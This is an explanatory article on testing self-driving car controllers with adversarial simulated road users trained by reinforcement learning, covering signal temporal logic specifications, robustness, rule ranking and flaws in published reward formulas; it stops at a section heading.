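# Testing self-driving cars with adversarial road users trained by reinforcement learning

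## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Testing with adversarial road users is used to find faults in the software that drives a car. Engineers run the software in a simulated car, surround it with other simulated road users, and train those road users by reinforcement learning until they can cause a collision or make the car violate some other design requirement. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The road users must follow rules of their own, because one that was free to drive backwards down a motorway could easily cause a crash without exposing a fault in the software.

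### The car, the other road users and the simulator

Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, call the car under test the ego agent, or ego. They call each road user trained against it an ado agent, "ado" being their abbreviation for "adversarial". The ego's control software stays the same throughout the test, and only the ado agents learn. Research on self-driving cars more often trains the car and treats the surrounding traffic as part of its environment. In this method, the car is part of the environment in which an ado agent learns. The car responds to the ado agent's actions in some regular way, which the ado agent learns to exploit.

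The paper lists other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights, the curve of the road and even the weather as possible ado agents. In the driving scenarios, however, Qin and colleagues trained only cars as ado agents, and the one traffic light changes on a fixed timetable. A tester can in principle handle several ado agents at once by treating them as a single agent whose action combines all of theirs, but the number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added. Three cars with three choices each have 27 joint choices at every step.

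All of this happens inside a simulator, a program that takes the positions and speeds of everyone on the road, together with what each of them does next, and computes where they are a moment later. An episode is one simulated run from a starting situation to its end. The driving scenarios run in CARLA, an open urban driving simulator, which cannot simply set a car going at a chosen speed. *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023), the final version of the same work, therefore lets both cars accelerate to the speeds they need, then teleports them to the right distance apart before starting the episode.

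### Why testers look for failures in simulation

Testing a car on real roads can be too dangerous while the system is still in development, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. It is also slow, and the Stanford thesis *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* argues that failures are too rare to rely on physical testing. A mathematical proof of safety would be stronger evidence than any amount of driving, but it is usually infeasible. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) attributes this difficulty to the number of other actors the system meets and its complicated policies for dealing with them. Automated vehicles now operate on public roads, as Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated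 and Human Traffic*.

Simulation makes testing safe, but it doesn't by itself make failures more frequent. According to Rahmani and colleagues, popular simulators typically move the surrounding cars by simple rules or by replaying recorded trajectories. Nothing steers such traffic toward situations that the ego handles badly. An episode of the car-following scenario took Qin and colleagues just under 30 seconds, so if a fault appeared once in a million episodes, running that many would take about eleven months. Using a trained adversary can avoid most of that wait.

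The drawback is that failure counts can't be used to estimate accident rates in ordinary traffic. If an ado agent causes a collision in 70% of episodes, that figure applies to a car facing an opponent trained to cause failures.

### Reinforcement learning, with a lead car as the learner

In the simplest driving scenario, two cars share one lane. The rear car, called the ego, has adaptive cruise control that adjusts the throttle to keep a safe distance. The lead car, called the ado agent, is trained to make the ego hit it.

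The state is the set of numbers that describe the situation at one moment. Three are enough here: the distance between the cars, the ego's speed and the lead car's speed. An action is what the agent does next. At each time step, the lead car picks one of three accelerations, which one can think of as braking, holding speed and speeding up. The ego's controller then reacts in its fixed way, and the simulator computes the next state.

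A policy is a mapping from states to actions. Here, it determines the lead car's acceleration in every situation the car might meet. For example, "Brake if the ego car is within 12 metres and closing, otherwise hold speed" is a crude policy. Training starts from a random policy and improves it.

In Qin and colleagues' set-up, the lead car receives its reward, a numerical score, only at the end of the episode. The reward is high if the ego broke its specification while the lead car kept its rules. The specification is a precise statement of what the ego must always or never do, such as never coming closer than a set distance. The discount factor, written γ, is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. One set of their car-following tests used γ = 0.99 and episodes of 20 steps, so a reward at the end counted at the start for 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its full value.

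The value function puts these pieces together. The value of a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy π:

$$V_\pi(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(x_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\right]$$

Here x is the state, a is the action that π picks in that state, and R is the reward. If the lead car is 20 steps from the end and on course for a final reward of 2, the value of its present state is about 1.64. The value function roughly indicates how dangerous each state is for the ego car. The value is presumably high when the ego is fast and close behind, and low when it is far back. Qin and colleagues suggest that designers use the value function to focus on regions where failures are common. They add that failures found there are likely to carry over to real roads, but they haven't tested this, since all their experiments took place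 in simulation.

### A pursuit on a grid

A small pursuit game from the 2019 work shows why a policy is worth the trouble of learning. The ego flees: at each time step it moves one cell away from the ado agent, and if it picks a direction that runs into a wall, it stays where it is. The ado agent pursues. It captures the ego when the distance between them, counted in steps along rows and columns, falls below a chosen number r, and the ego's specification is to avoid capture for k time steps. (The accompanying formula requires a distance greater than r, so a distance of exactly r is safe by the wording and a failure by the formula. For the illustration it makes no difference.)

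In a drawing by Qin and colleagues, the ado agent moves up three times and left twice, and the ego ends up trapped in the top left corner. A conventional testing tool would return those five moves as a list that leads to a failure. If the ego instead starts in the top left corner and the ado agent in the bottom right, the ego survives a replay of the same moves. On a five-by-five grid, for example, those corners are eight steps apart, so the ado agent stops three steps short. A change to the ego would also make the replay fail. If new software let the ego move two cells at a time, Qin and colleagues think the old list would almost certainly fail to trap it.

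Control engineers call such a list open-loop, meaning that nothing that happens along the way can change it. A policy is closed-loop, meaning that the agent consults it at every step using the current state, so its moves depend on where the ego has actually gone. For the pursuer, a policy might be "go left if the ego is to the left, otherwise go up if it is above". Starting from the bottom right corner, a pursuer with this rule does not stop after five moves, because the ego is still above it.

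A rule this simple will not always catch the ego. Once the pursuer is in the same row as a cornered ego, the ego can get farther away by moving down the side wall, and the chase starts again. This is a reason to learn the policy instead of writing it by hand. Even the trained pursuer caught the ego from only about 68% of the starting positions when the ego moved two cells at a time on a four-by-four grid.

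There are also far more possible policies than sequences. If the pursuer has four possible moves, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of five moves, and a computer can quickly try them all. A policy needs a move for every state, and a four-by-four grid has 16 × 15 = 240 ways to place two agents on different cells. That makes 4²⁴⁰ policies, a number with 145 digits. Reinforcement learning is feasible because it gradually adjusts one policy, using the states it visits, instead of trying every policy.

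A fixed sequence of moves that ends in a failure is still useful, because it proves that a fault exists and an engineer can replay it as long as nothing changes. But Qin and colleagues intend their method for pre-merge tests, the quick checks that a code change must pass before it joins the main version of the software. A full new search takes too long at that point, and a recorded sequence may no longer cause the failure in the altered car. A policy that reacts to what the car does may still find the failure again.

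### Why the ado agent needs rules

The adversary's movement must be limited, because a test that even the best controller fails can't distinguish it from the worst. On the grid, a pursuer that could jump straight onto the ego's cell would win on the first move, from any start, against any ego, so Qin and colleagues limit it to one cell per time step in each direction. Similarly, if the lead car on a motorway may reverse, no cruise control can be safe, and finding a collision is trivial.

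Each ado agent therefore gets ado rules, which it must follow for a failure to count. It must stay within the speed limit, and it must not reverse or run a red light. Writing these rules takes judgement, and they can also be too strict. Real drivers do brake hard, so a rule that forbade the lead car to do so would make many mediocre cruise control systems look excellent.

The tester has the ego's specification and fixed controller, a set of rules for each ado agent, and a simulator that can run the ego and ado agents together. The tester must find ado behaviour in which the ego breaks its specification while every ado agent follows its own rules. Qin and colleagues write both the specification and the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time, so that a program can check them.

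Taken strictly, the definition requires a policy that guarantees both outcomes. The trained agents fall short of that, and the best of the lane-changing cars caused a collision in about 76% of episodes. The method can expose faults but cannot certify that there are none. A search may find no faults because the car being tested is sound or because the training was poor, and the tester cannot tell which from that result alone.

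### Where the method comes from

Falsification is the search for a run on which a system violates its specification. It developed around cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, and two of its standard tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, date from 2010 and 2011. Such tools treat the system as a black box and use numerical optimisation to look for inputs that make it fail. In 2018, Akazaki and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to the search. It helps more in some cases than in others, and *Falsification of Cyber Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* singles out two factors, whether the learning algorithm has access to the system's internal dynamics and whether the failures have a structure that it can learn.

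A second line of work, adaptive stress testing (AST), came from aviation. It uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely failure, and it goes back at least to a 2015 conference paper on airborne collision avoidance, cited in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020). *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. That same year, Koren and colleagues extended the method to self-driving cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*.

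Qin and colleagues present their work as an extension of AST. They object that AST users must design the reward by hand, which is laborious and easy to get wrong. They instead derive their reward from the written specification and rules. This difference is smaller than it was, since the 2020 AST paper also does without heuristic rewards. They also claim that the trained agent remains useful after the ego changes.

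They first posted the work in 2019, later revised it under the title about reusable agents, and published the final version at the MEMOCODE conference in September 2023. The revision and the final version have the same core argument. The final version moves the traffic-light scenario from the appendix into the main text and adds a larger check of how well the lead car copes with new starting states. It also drops the pursuit game from the introduction, although its experiments section still refers the reader there for the pursuer's rules.

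Researchers have since combined the two lines of work. In 2026, a team including Gilpin and Fremont proposed a falsification framework that uses reinforcement learning to look for complex adversarial manoeuvres across a range of driving scenarios. They compared it with existing falsification methods on efficiency and on the variety and quality of the failures found.

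## Writing the car's specification and the agent's rules

Qin and colleagues write the ego's specification and the ado rules in signal temporal logic (STL). An STL formula is either true or false of a recorded run, and a program can also compute the margin by which the run satisfies or violates it. The ado agent learns from that margin. If the formula is looser than the English rule it stands for, the agent can learn to exploit the difference.

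### How to read a formula

A program evaluates an STL formula on a trace, the recorded states of all agents over one simulated run. The simplest formula is a predicate, which compares a quantity from the trace with a constant. For example, d ≥ 4.7 is true at any moment when the distance d is at least 4.7 metres. The symbols ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and ⇒ (implies) build larger formulas from predicates.

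The operator G, for "globally", means "always". The formula G[0,20](d ≥ 4.7) is true if the distance is at least 4.7 m at every moment from 0 to 20 seconds. F means "eventually", or at least once, so F[0,20](d < 4.7) is true if the distance drops below 4.7 m at any moment in that time. The two formulas are negations of each other, so a tester can write "never closer than 4.7 m" as either G(d ≥ 4.7) or ¬F(d < 4.7).

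Operators can also be nested, in which case the inner interval starts at each moment the outer operator checks. For example, G[0,17](d < 10 ⇒ F[0,3](d ≥ 15)) means that whenever the gap is under 10 m during the first 17 seconds, the ego must open it to at least 15 m within three seconds. In a 20-second run the outer interval has to stop at 17, because the last check needs three more seconds of trace. With the operators in the opposite order, F[0,17] G[0,3](d ≥ 15) requires only that the gap stay at 15 m or more for one three-second stretch of the run.

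### Robustness

Robustness measures by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula. For the predicate d ≥ 4.7 it is d − 4.7, and for v ≤ 30 it is 30 − v. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. Over time, the usual definition is:

$$\rho(\mathbf{G}\varphi) = \min_t \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(\mathbf{F}\varphi) = \max_t \rho(\varphi, t)$$

"Always" takes the minimum robustness over time because one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment satisfies it. *Natural Adversaries* (2024), which is about testing cars with realistic roadside objects, gives the example of a car whose speed must always stay below 100 km/h. If the car peaks at 90, the robustness is 10.

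Now suppose the ego's specification is G(d ≥ 4.7) and the lead car's rule is G(0.1 ≤ v ≤ 30), with speeds in metres per second. A run of four time steps might look like this:

| Time step | Distance d (m) | d − 4.7 | Lead car's speed v (m/s) | Margin to the nearer speed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.3 | 12 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 2.3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
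| Minimum | | **−0.2** | | **0.3** |

The specification has robustness −0.2 (and its negation +0.2), so the ego violated it. The lead car's rule has robustness 0.3, so the lead car obeyed it, which makes the run a valid failure.

A robustness of zero is ambiguous. Qin and colleagues treat a specification as satisfied when its robustness is zero or more, so at exactly 4.7 m both the specification and its negation are true. They avoid this in the reward for the ado rules by treating a rule as kept only if its robustness is strictly above zero.

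Robustness also ignores duration. A gap of 4.5 m scores −0.2 whether it lasts for one time step or ten seconds. One alternative is to add up the violations over the whole run. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tried both versions of their rules about distance to other vehicles in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark of driving rules and scenarios. They used each version to judge which of two recorded trajectories was better, and only six judgements changed.

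Units are a bigger problem. If a tester joins the two statements above with "and", the result is the smaller of 0.2 metres and 0.3 metres per second, a comparison with no physical meaning. If the distance is measured in centimetres instead, its value rises to 20 and the result becomes the speed value, 0.3. Qin and colleagues avoid the comparison by checking each rule separately in their reward, and they mention work by Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini on scaling such values automatically.

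### The problem in symbols

With ψ for the ego's specification and φ for an ado agent's rules, Qin and colleagues look for policies that produce runs in which

$$\forall i:\ s_{\text{ado}_i} \models \varphi_{\text{ado}_i} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{ego}} \not\models \psi_{\text{ego}}$$

Here s is an agent's part of the trace, ⊨ means "satisfies", and i runs over the ado agents. In terms of robustness, every ado rule must come out positive and the ego's specification negative. (Strictly, the distance between two cars isn't part of either car's own state. The ego's part of the trace has to include it for the formula to make sense.)

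A run can therefore end in four ways, depending on whether the ego failed and whether the ado agent kept its rules. *Automatic Testing and Falsification with Dynamically Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2019), the first version of the work, counted all four during training. This is useful because a rise in collisions reveals little about the ego if the lead car is breaking its rules to cause them.

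If the ego has several requirements, violating any one of them violates the specification. *Natural Adversaries* uses a method from an earlier tool, LawBreaker, to split such a specification into separate violation goals. For example, "Always keep your distance and stay under the limit" becomes one goal for violating the distance requirement and another for violating the speed limit. A tester could train a separate ado agent for each goal, since a single agent might learn to cause only the easiest violation.

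### The published formulas

Qin and colleagues' final version has these formulas for the three driving scenarios:

| Scenario | Agent | Rule in English | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | Ego | Avoid a collision | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}(d \ge d_{\text{safe}})$ |
| Car following | Ado | Stay between the minimum speed and the speed limit | $\mathbf{G}(v_{\min} \le v_{\text{ado}} \le v_{\text{lim}})$ |
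| Lane change | Ego | Avoid a collision | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}(d_2 \ge d_{\text{safe}})$ |
| Lane change | Ado | Always be in front of the ego when merging | $d_{\text{long}} > d_{\text{safe}}$ |
| Yellow light | Ego | Don't run the red light | $\neg\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}(\ell_R \wedge d_{\ell,\text{ego}} \in [-\delta, 0])$ |
| Yellow light | Ado | Don't drive backwards | $\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}(v_{\text{ado}} < v_{\text{lim}})$ |
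| Yellow light | Ado | Don't run the red light | $\neg\mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}(\ell_R \wedge d_{\ell,\text{ado}} \in [-\delta, 0])$ |

T is the maximum length of an episode. In the lane-change scenario, d_long is the distance between the cars along the road, d_lat is the distance across it, and d₂ is the straight-line distance, √(d_long² + d_lat²). In the yellow-light scenario, ℓ_R is true when the light is red, and d_ℓ is a car's position relative to where it should stop. d_ℓ is positive before that point and reaches −δ at the light, where δ could be the width of the junction.

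In the car-following scenario, Qin and colleagues set d_safe to 4.7 m and call it a minimum safe following distance. They measure it from front bumper to front bumper, so it includes the lead car's length of 4.54 m and leaves a gap of only 0.16 m between the cars. An ego approaching a stationary car at 12 m/s would cover that gap in about 13 milliseconds. The formula is a reasonable test for a collision, but an ego could follow half a metre behind the lead car indefinitely without violating it.

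The final version also uses d_safe for the cruise control's target distance. If this is taken literally, a controller matching the lead car's speed would settle 16 cm behind it, on the edge of violating its own specification, and a collision would be easy to cause. This is probably a notation error, since the 2019 version uses separate symbols for the controller's target and the collision threshold.

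The threshold matters to the results as well. In 2019 Qin and colleagues reported that the lead car succeeded more often when they raised it, reaching about 76% of 371 training episodes at 5.5 m. (The final version prints the same success rates and episode counts for the lane-change scenario, so it's unclear which experiment produced them.)

The lead car has a minimum speed, v_min, because stopping on a motorway breaks a traffic rule. The final version sets v_min to 0.1. If the unit is metres per second, the lead car may drive at 0.36 km/h, which is practically a stop. The formula does exclude reversing.

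Raising v_min to a realistic motorway speed would be too strict because it would forbid emergency braking. A tester could instead allow brief dips in speed with a rule such as G[0,T−3](v < 5 ⇒ F[0,3](v ≥ 5)). The lead car could then brake almost to a standstill, but would have to return to at least 5 m/s within three seconds.

The lane-change rule has a more serious gap. Qin and colleagues write that the ado agent should always be in front of the ego when it tries to merge, since it could otherwise drive into the ego's side every time. But the formula d_long > d_safe lacks the temporal operator G, and by their convention a formula without a temporal operator applies only at time zero. Their table also labels it as a rule about the initial position. An ado agent could therefore start in front, drop back alongside and swerve into the ego without breaking the rule.

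Adding the missing G doesn't work either, because the straight-line distance d₂ can never be smaller than d_long. If d_long always stays above d_safe, so does d₂, and the ego can't violate its specification. The ado agent would then be training for an impossible task. One repair is to apply the rule only when the car crosses the lane marking, as in G(cross ⇒ d_long > d_safe). The ego may still fail afterwards by braking too late.

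The ego's half of the lane-change test is doubtful too. Qin and colleagues give the value of 4.7 m only for car following. If it also applies here, the formula counts two cars side by side in lanes 3.6 m apart as too close, even though they haven't touched, so it can't distinguish a crash from ordinary overtaking. The runs that Qin and colleagues describe do include real crashes, however.

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues avoid this by defining a collision as an overlap between the outlines of two road users. They write separate rules for the clearance in front, on the left and on the right, each with its own threshold.

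For the yellow light, the rule described in the text is that the ado agent must not drive backwards, but the formula only caps its speed. With a limit of 30 m/s, a car reversing at 5 m/s has a speed of −5 and scores 35, higher than any car driving forward. Writing 0 ≤ v_ado < v_lim would fix this, provided the simulator gives reversing cars a negative speed. The missing lower bound caused no problem in the run that Qin and colleagues describe, where the ado agent drove forward and cleared the junction on yellow.

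Another problem is that the forbidden interval [−δ, 0] includes 0, where a car should stop, so a car that stops exactly there counts as running the red light. Excluding 0 from the interval would fix this. The formula also counts a car as running the light if it entered on yellow and was still in the junction when the light turned red. The published failure is of this kind, and it would not be an offence in places where drivers may lawfully enter on yellow.

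### Ranking the rules

An ado agent with several rules will break some of them early in training, and the tester has to decide which violations are worse. Qin and colleagues base their approach on rulebooks, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars and described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a number. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations. Unlike robustness, the number is the same whether the car barely complies or complies with room to spare. Censi and colleagues want the function to stay useful when a car has to break a rule. If the function for a 45 km/h limit returns 1 for any excess, the number doesn't change when a speeding car slows down a little but stays over the limit. They suggest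 counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess.

The rules also have an order of priority. If the order is a single list, the highest-ranked rule on which two outcomes differ determines which outcome is better. A car that can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double line will cross the line, because the collision rule ranks higher. The order can also be partial. Some rules may share a rank, and others may have no ranking relative to each other, which leaves the choice to whoever builds the car.

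Suppose an ado agent must not reverse, must not run red lights and must not speed, in that order of importance. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues turn such a ranking into a score by giving each rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it, so the weights here are 4, 2 and 1. Speeding through a red light breaks two rules and scores 3, which is still better than the 4 for reversing. In 2019, Qin and colleagues had fewer rules to rank in the car-following scenario, and they gave the minimum speed and the speed limit equal priority.

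Ranking rules one by one becomes impractical as their number grows. The 19 driving rules in *ScenicRules* have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues therefore sort the rules into groups by purpose and rank the groups, with collisions first and rules about road layout next. The resulting ranking agreed with people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in about 81% of cases. This is close to the most that could be expected, since the typical person in the same data agreed with the majority about 84% of the time.

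They also found that the wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. The rule on keeping to the correct side of the road originally applied to the car's whole outline. Applying it only to the car's centre changed 69 preferences and lowered the agreement to 79%.

A rulebook needs more rules as it covers more territory. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. A tester can safely add a new rule at the lowest priority because all earlier comparisons still hold, but adding it anywhere else may reverse some of them.

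Censi and colleagues designed rulebooks to rank rules for a car that sometimes can't satisfy them all. But a failure that an ado agent finds counts only if the agent kept all its rules, so the ranking affects how the agent learns, not which failures are valid.

The ranking affects the verdict when the ego has a long specification. When Chang, Beyazit and colleagues tested two driving programs, at least one rule was broken in 77% to 99% of the simulated runs, depending on the program and the set of scenarios. With so many runs violating the specification, the tester needs the ranking to find the serious ones.

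### An attacker that must stay safe

The 2026 framework from Gilpin and Fremont's team has a stricter idea of success. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, require the attacking car to cause an accident among the cars behind it while staying out of trouble itself. They write this in metric temporal logic, a relative of STL in which G and F have the same meaning:

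$$\psi = \Big(\mathbf{F}\bigvee_{i=1}^{N-1} \neg\varphi_i\Big) \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\varphi_0, \qquad \varphi_i = (d_{i,i+1} > d_{\text{safe}})$$

The attacker is car 0, and φᵢ means that car i is a safe distance from the next one. The first part of ψ requires some pair of victims to come too close to each other at some moment. The second part requires the attacker to stay a safe distance from the next car throughout.

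Suppose d_safe is 5 m, two of the victims come within 4 m of each other, and the attacker's gap never falls below 8 m. The first part scores 1, the second scores 3, and the whole formula scores 1. If the attacker's gap had fallen to 4.5 m at any point, the formula would have scored −0.5 and the attack would have failed.

In Qin and colleagues' car-following test, the lead car succeeds by getting the ego to run into it. That would be a failure under the stricter formula, which rules out an attacker that sacrifices itself. But the stricter formula needs at least two cars behind the attacker, so it can't replace the specification in a test with a single ego. It also contains no traffic laws, so an attacker could speed or drive on the wrong side of the road and still satisfy ψ.

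The notation is also easy to misread. Qin and colleagues use ψ for what the ego must satisfy, while Chang, Vargas and colleagues use it for the attacker's goal. Chang, Vargas and colleagues also write that the attacker learns commands that "violate" ψ, although they reward it for satisfying ψ.

### Testing a formula before training

Most of these gaps show up on traces short enough to type by hand. The following examples assume a d_safe of 4.7 m, a speed limit of 30 m/s and a δ of 5 m:

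| Formula under test | Hand-made trace | Verdict in English | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car's speed rule | Speeds 12, 6, 1, 0.2 | Broken: the car has all but stopped | 0.1 |
| Ado's lane-change rule | d_long 8, 5, 2 | Broken: the car drops back alongside | 3.3 |
| Ego's lane-change specification | d_long 6, 3, 0 with d_lat 3.6 | Kept: the cars stay in their own lanes | −1.1 |
| Ado's yellow-light speed rule | Speeds 5, 0, −5 | Broken: the car reverses | 25 |
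| Ego's yellow-light specification | Positions 10, 4, 0, 0, with the light red from the third step | Kept: the car stops where it should | 0 |

In the first four rows the sign contradicts the English verdict. The last row is worse, because the formula is false while its robustness of zero counts as satisfied. A tester can run the same kind of check on any new formula:

1. Write the rule in English, then type one trace that clearly keeps it and one that clearly breaks it. Decide what sign each should have before running the program. This catches reversed signs and missing operators.
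2. Add a trace that sits exactly on each threshold, and check that the true-or-false verdict and the robustness agree.
3. Try to cheat. Type the most unreasonable behaviour that the formula still permits, such as crawling, reversing or dropping back, and tighten the formula if a person would call it a breach.
4. Evaluate the specification and the ado rules together. Find at least one trace in which the ego fails while the ado agent keeps every rule. If there is none, as with the lane-change rule after adding G, training can't succeed.
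5. Find a trace in which a sensible ego passes while the ado agent drives as aggressively as its rules allow. If there is none, the ado rules are too loose or the specification is too strict. A hand-made trace may be physically impossible, so repeat this step and the previous one in the simulator with a scripted ado agent.
6. Keep the traces and run them again whenever someone changes a formula, a threshold or the way the simulator measures distance.

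## Turning the rules into a reward

An ado agent learns from a single number, so the tester has to combine the ego's specification and the ado rules into one score. The highest scores should go to runs in which the ego fails while the ado agent follows its rules, and the agent should never score higher by breaking a rule. Qin and colleagues published two designs for this score, but neither is safe to copy exactly as printed.

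### A bonus and penalties at every time step

In an early version of their work, Qin and colleagues gave the ado agent a bonus λ_g when the ego failed and subtracted a penalty λᵢ for each rule i that the agent broke. The intended reward for one time step can be written as

$$R_t = \lambda_g\,[\text{ego fails at } t] \;-\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,[\text{agent breaks rule } i \text{ at } t]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The signs in the printed equation don't match the words around it. The bonus term conflicts with the paper's definition of the agent's goal, and the rule term conflicts with the explanation that accompanies it. The words are the better guide. With the bonus reversed, the lead car would learn to keep the ego safe, and with the penalties reversed it would learn to drive backwards.

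The agent can collect the bonus at every step, so Qin and colleagues require each penalty to exceed the bonus times the number of steps, N (λᵢ > Nλ_g). They set the bonus to 10 and the penalties to 100, which meets the condition only if an episode has fewer than ten steps, but they don't give N for these experiments. One set of their later car-following tests used 20 steps. At that length, the penalties would have to be above 200.

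Suppose the lead car in a 20-step episode drives backwards for one step, hits the ego, and stays in contact with it for 15 steps. The agent loses 100 for driving backwards and gains 150 for the contact. The net reward of 50 equals that of a lawful failure lasting five steps, so the agent has little reason to prefer the lawful one. If the simulator ends the episode at the first collision, the agent can collect the bonus only once, and a penalty of 100 is more than enough.

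Equal penalties also give every rule the same importance. That suited the car-following test, whose two rules ranked equally. If some rules ranked above others, equal penalties would be wrong, because two minor offences would carry a larger total penalty than one serious offence.

### One reward at the end of the episode

The later design gives no reward until the final step T. If the ado agent has kept every rule, its reward is the robustness of the ego's failure, ρ(¬ψ). If it has broken any, the reward depends only on the most important rule it broke. Qin and colleagues limit robustness to a range from ρ_min to ρ_max, with ρ_max = −ρ_min, so that no run can score outside it. The intended reward is

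$$R_T = \begin{cases} \rho(\neg\psi_{\text{ego}}, s) & \text{if } \rho(c, s) > 0 \text{ for every rule } c \\ -M\,|\rho_{\min}| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here M counts the rules that rank no higher than the most important broken one, including that rule itself.

Take the earlier ranking, with reversing as the worst offence, then running a red light, then speeding, and limit robustness to the range from −1 to 1. Breaking only the speed limit gives M = 1, running a red light gives M = 2, and reversing gives M = 3. If the ego's specification is to stay at least 4.7 m away, different runs score as follows:

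| What happens | Intended reward | 2023 formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| Ado agent keeps all rules, distance falls to 4.6 m | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ado agent keeps all rules, distance never falls below 5.2 m | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ado agent keeps all rules and stays far away | −1 | −1 |
| Ado agent exceeds the limit by 1 m/s | −1 | 1 |
| Ado agent exceeds the limit by 20 m/s and the ego crashes | −1 | 1 |
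| Ado agent runs a red light | −2 | 2 |
| Ado agent reverses | −3 | 3 |
| Ado agent reverses, runs a red light and speeds | −3 | 3 |

The right-hand column comes from a sign error. The 2023 version defines ρ_min as negative and then gives the penalty as −Mρ_min, which is positive. An agent trained on that formula would earn 3 for reversing and at most 1 for a lawful failure. The earlier revision about reusable agents defines ρ_min as positive. This correctly makes the penalty negative, but the range of allowed robustness then has a positive lower bound and a negative upper bound, so it is empty.

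Under the definition, each rule ranked no higher than the broken one contributes ρ_min, so when ρ_min is negative the total is Mρ_min, or −M|ρ_min|. Qin and colleagues presumably used this version in their code, since they show a lane-changing car that learned to cause a crash without breaking traffic rules.

### What the lemma proves

Qin and colleagues state a lemma about this reward and call it soundness. Suppose the ado agent breaks at least one rule in each of two runs, s₁ and s₂, and let c₁ and c₂ be the most important rule broken in each. If c₁ ranks below c₂, then R(s₁) > R(s₂).

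To prove this, let n₁ be the number of rules ranked no higher than c₁, and n₂ the number ranked no higher than c₂. Every rule counted in n₁ is also counted in n₂, and n₂ also includes c₂, so n₂ > n₁. The rewards are −n₁|ρ_min| and −n₂|ρ_min|, and the first is larger. With the signs printed in 2023, the same argument would prove the opposite.

The lemma therefore means the agent can't gain by breaking an important rule to keep a minor one. The comparison between lawful and unlawful runs follows from the limits on robustness, not from the lemma. A lawful run scores at least −|ρ_min|, an unlawful one scores at most −|ρ_min|, and a lawful run in which the ego fails by any margin scores above zero.

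Qin and colleagues claim more than this by listing as a contribution a reward mechanism that "guarantees" that the ado agents keep their rules while the ego fails. Such behaviour earns the highest reward if it is possible, but training may still stop at something worse. It would therefore still be useful to check the trained agents. In the early version, they planned to do this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold, and to retrain agents that failed the check.

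### Runs that the reward can't tell apart

Several rows in the table above give the same score to very different behavior. A lawful run in which nothing happens scores −1, and so does speeding. So an agent that hasn't yet learned how to threaten the ego loses no reward by speeding, as long as it breaks no other rule.

If the limits are −1 and 1 and distance is in metres, many different runs tie. Any lawful run in which the distance never falls below 5.7 m scores −1. That distance includes the lead car's length, so the gap between the cars only has to stay above 1.16 m. In one of the paper's failing examples, the cars start 15 m apart. An untrained lead car would rarely close that distance by accident, so nearly all its early runs would get the same score.

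Wider limits help. With a range from −20 to 20, a lawful run that never brings the cars closer than 15 m scores −10.3, one that reaches 10 m scores −5.3, and speeding brings a penalty of 20. But a real failure then scores barely more than a near miss. The bumpers touch at 4.54 m, so a collision scores only about 0.16, whether the ego hits the lead car at walking pace or at 15 m/s. (In tests from starting states most like a known failure, Qin and colleagues measured an average robustness of 0.13.) A tester can add a fixed bonus for any lawful failure to widen the gap, and a term for impact speed if violent crashes matter more.

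Another weakness is that breaking the top rule alone carries the same penalty as breaking all three, so once the car has reversed, it can also speed and run red lights without further penalty. The weights of 4, 2 and 1 from *ScenicRules* would instead give −4 for reversing alone and −7 for all three offences.

The penalty also ignores how badly the agent broke the rule, a flaw that Censi and colleagues designed their rulebooks to avoid. A small change brings their idea into the reward:

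$$R_T = -(M + \sigma)\,|\rho_{\min}|, \qquad 0 < \sigma < 1$$

where σ grows with the severity of the most important violation. For speeding, σ could be e/(1 + e), with e the excess in metres per second. A car that is 1 m/s over then scores −1.5, and one that is 20 m/s over scores about −1.95. The lemma still holds, because σ never reaches 1 and so can't push a minor offence past a serious one. The tie with harmless lawful runs also disappears.

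A rule with a robustness of exactly zero counts as broken. If a tester forbids reversing with the formula G(v ≥ 0), the rule's robustness falls to zero when the car stops at a red light, and the car receives the full penalty for reversing. Writing v ≥ −0.1 instead avoids this.

### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

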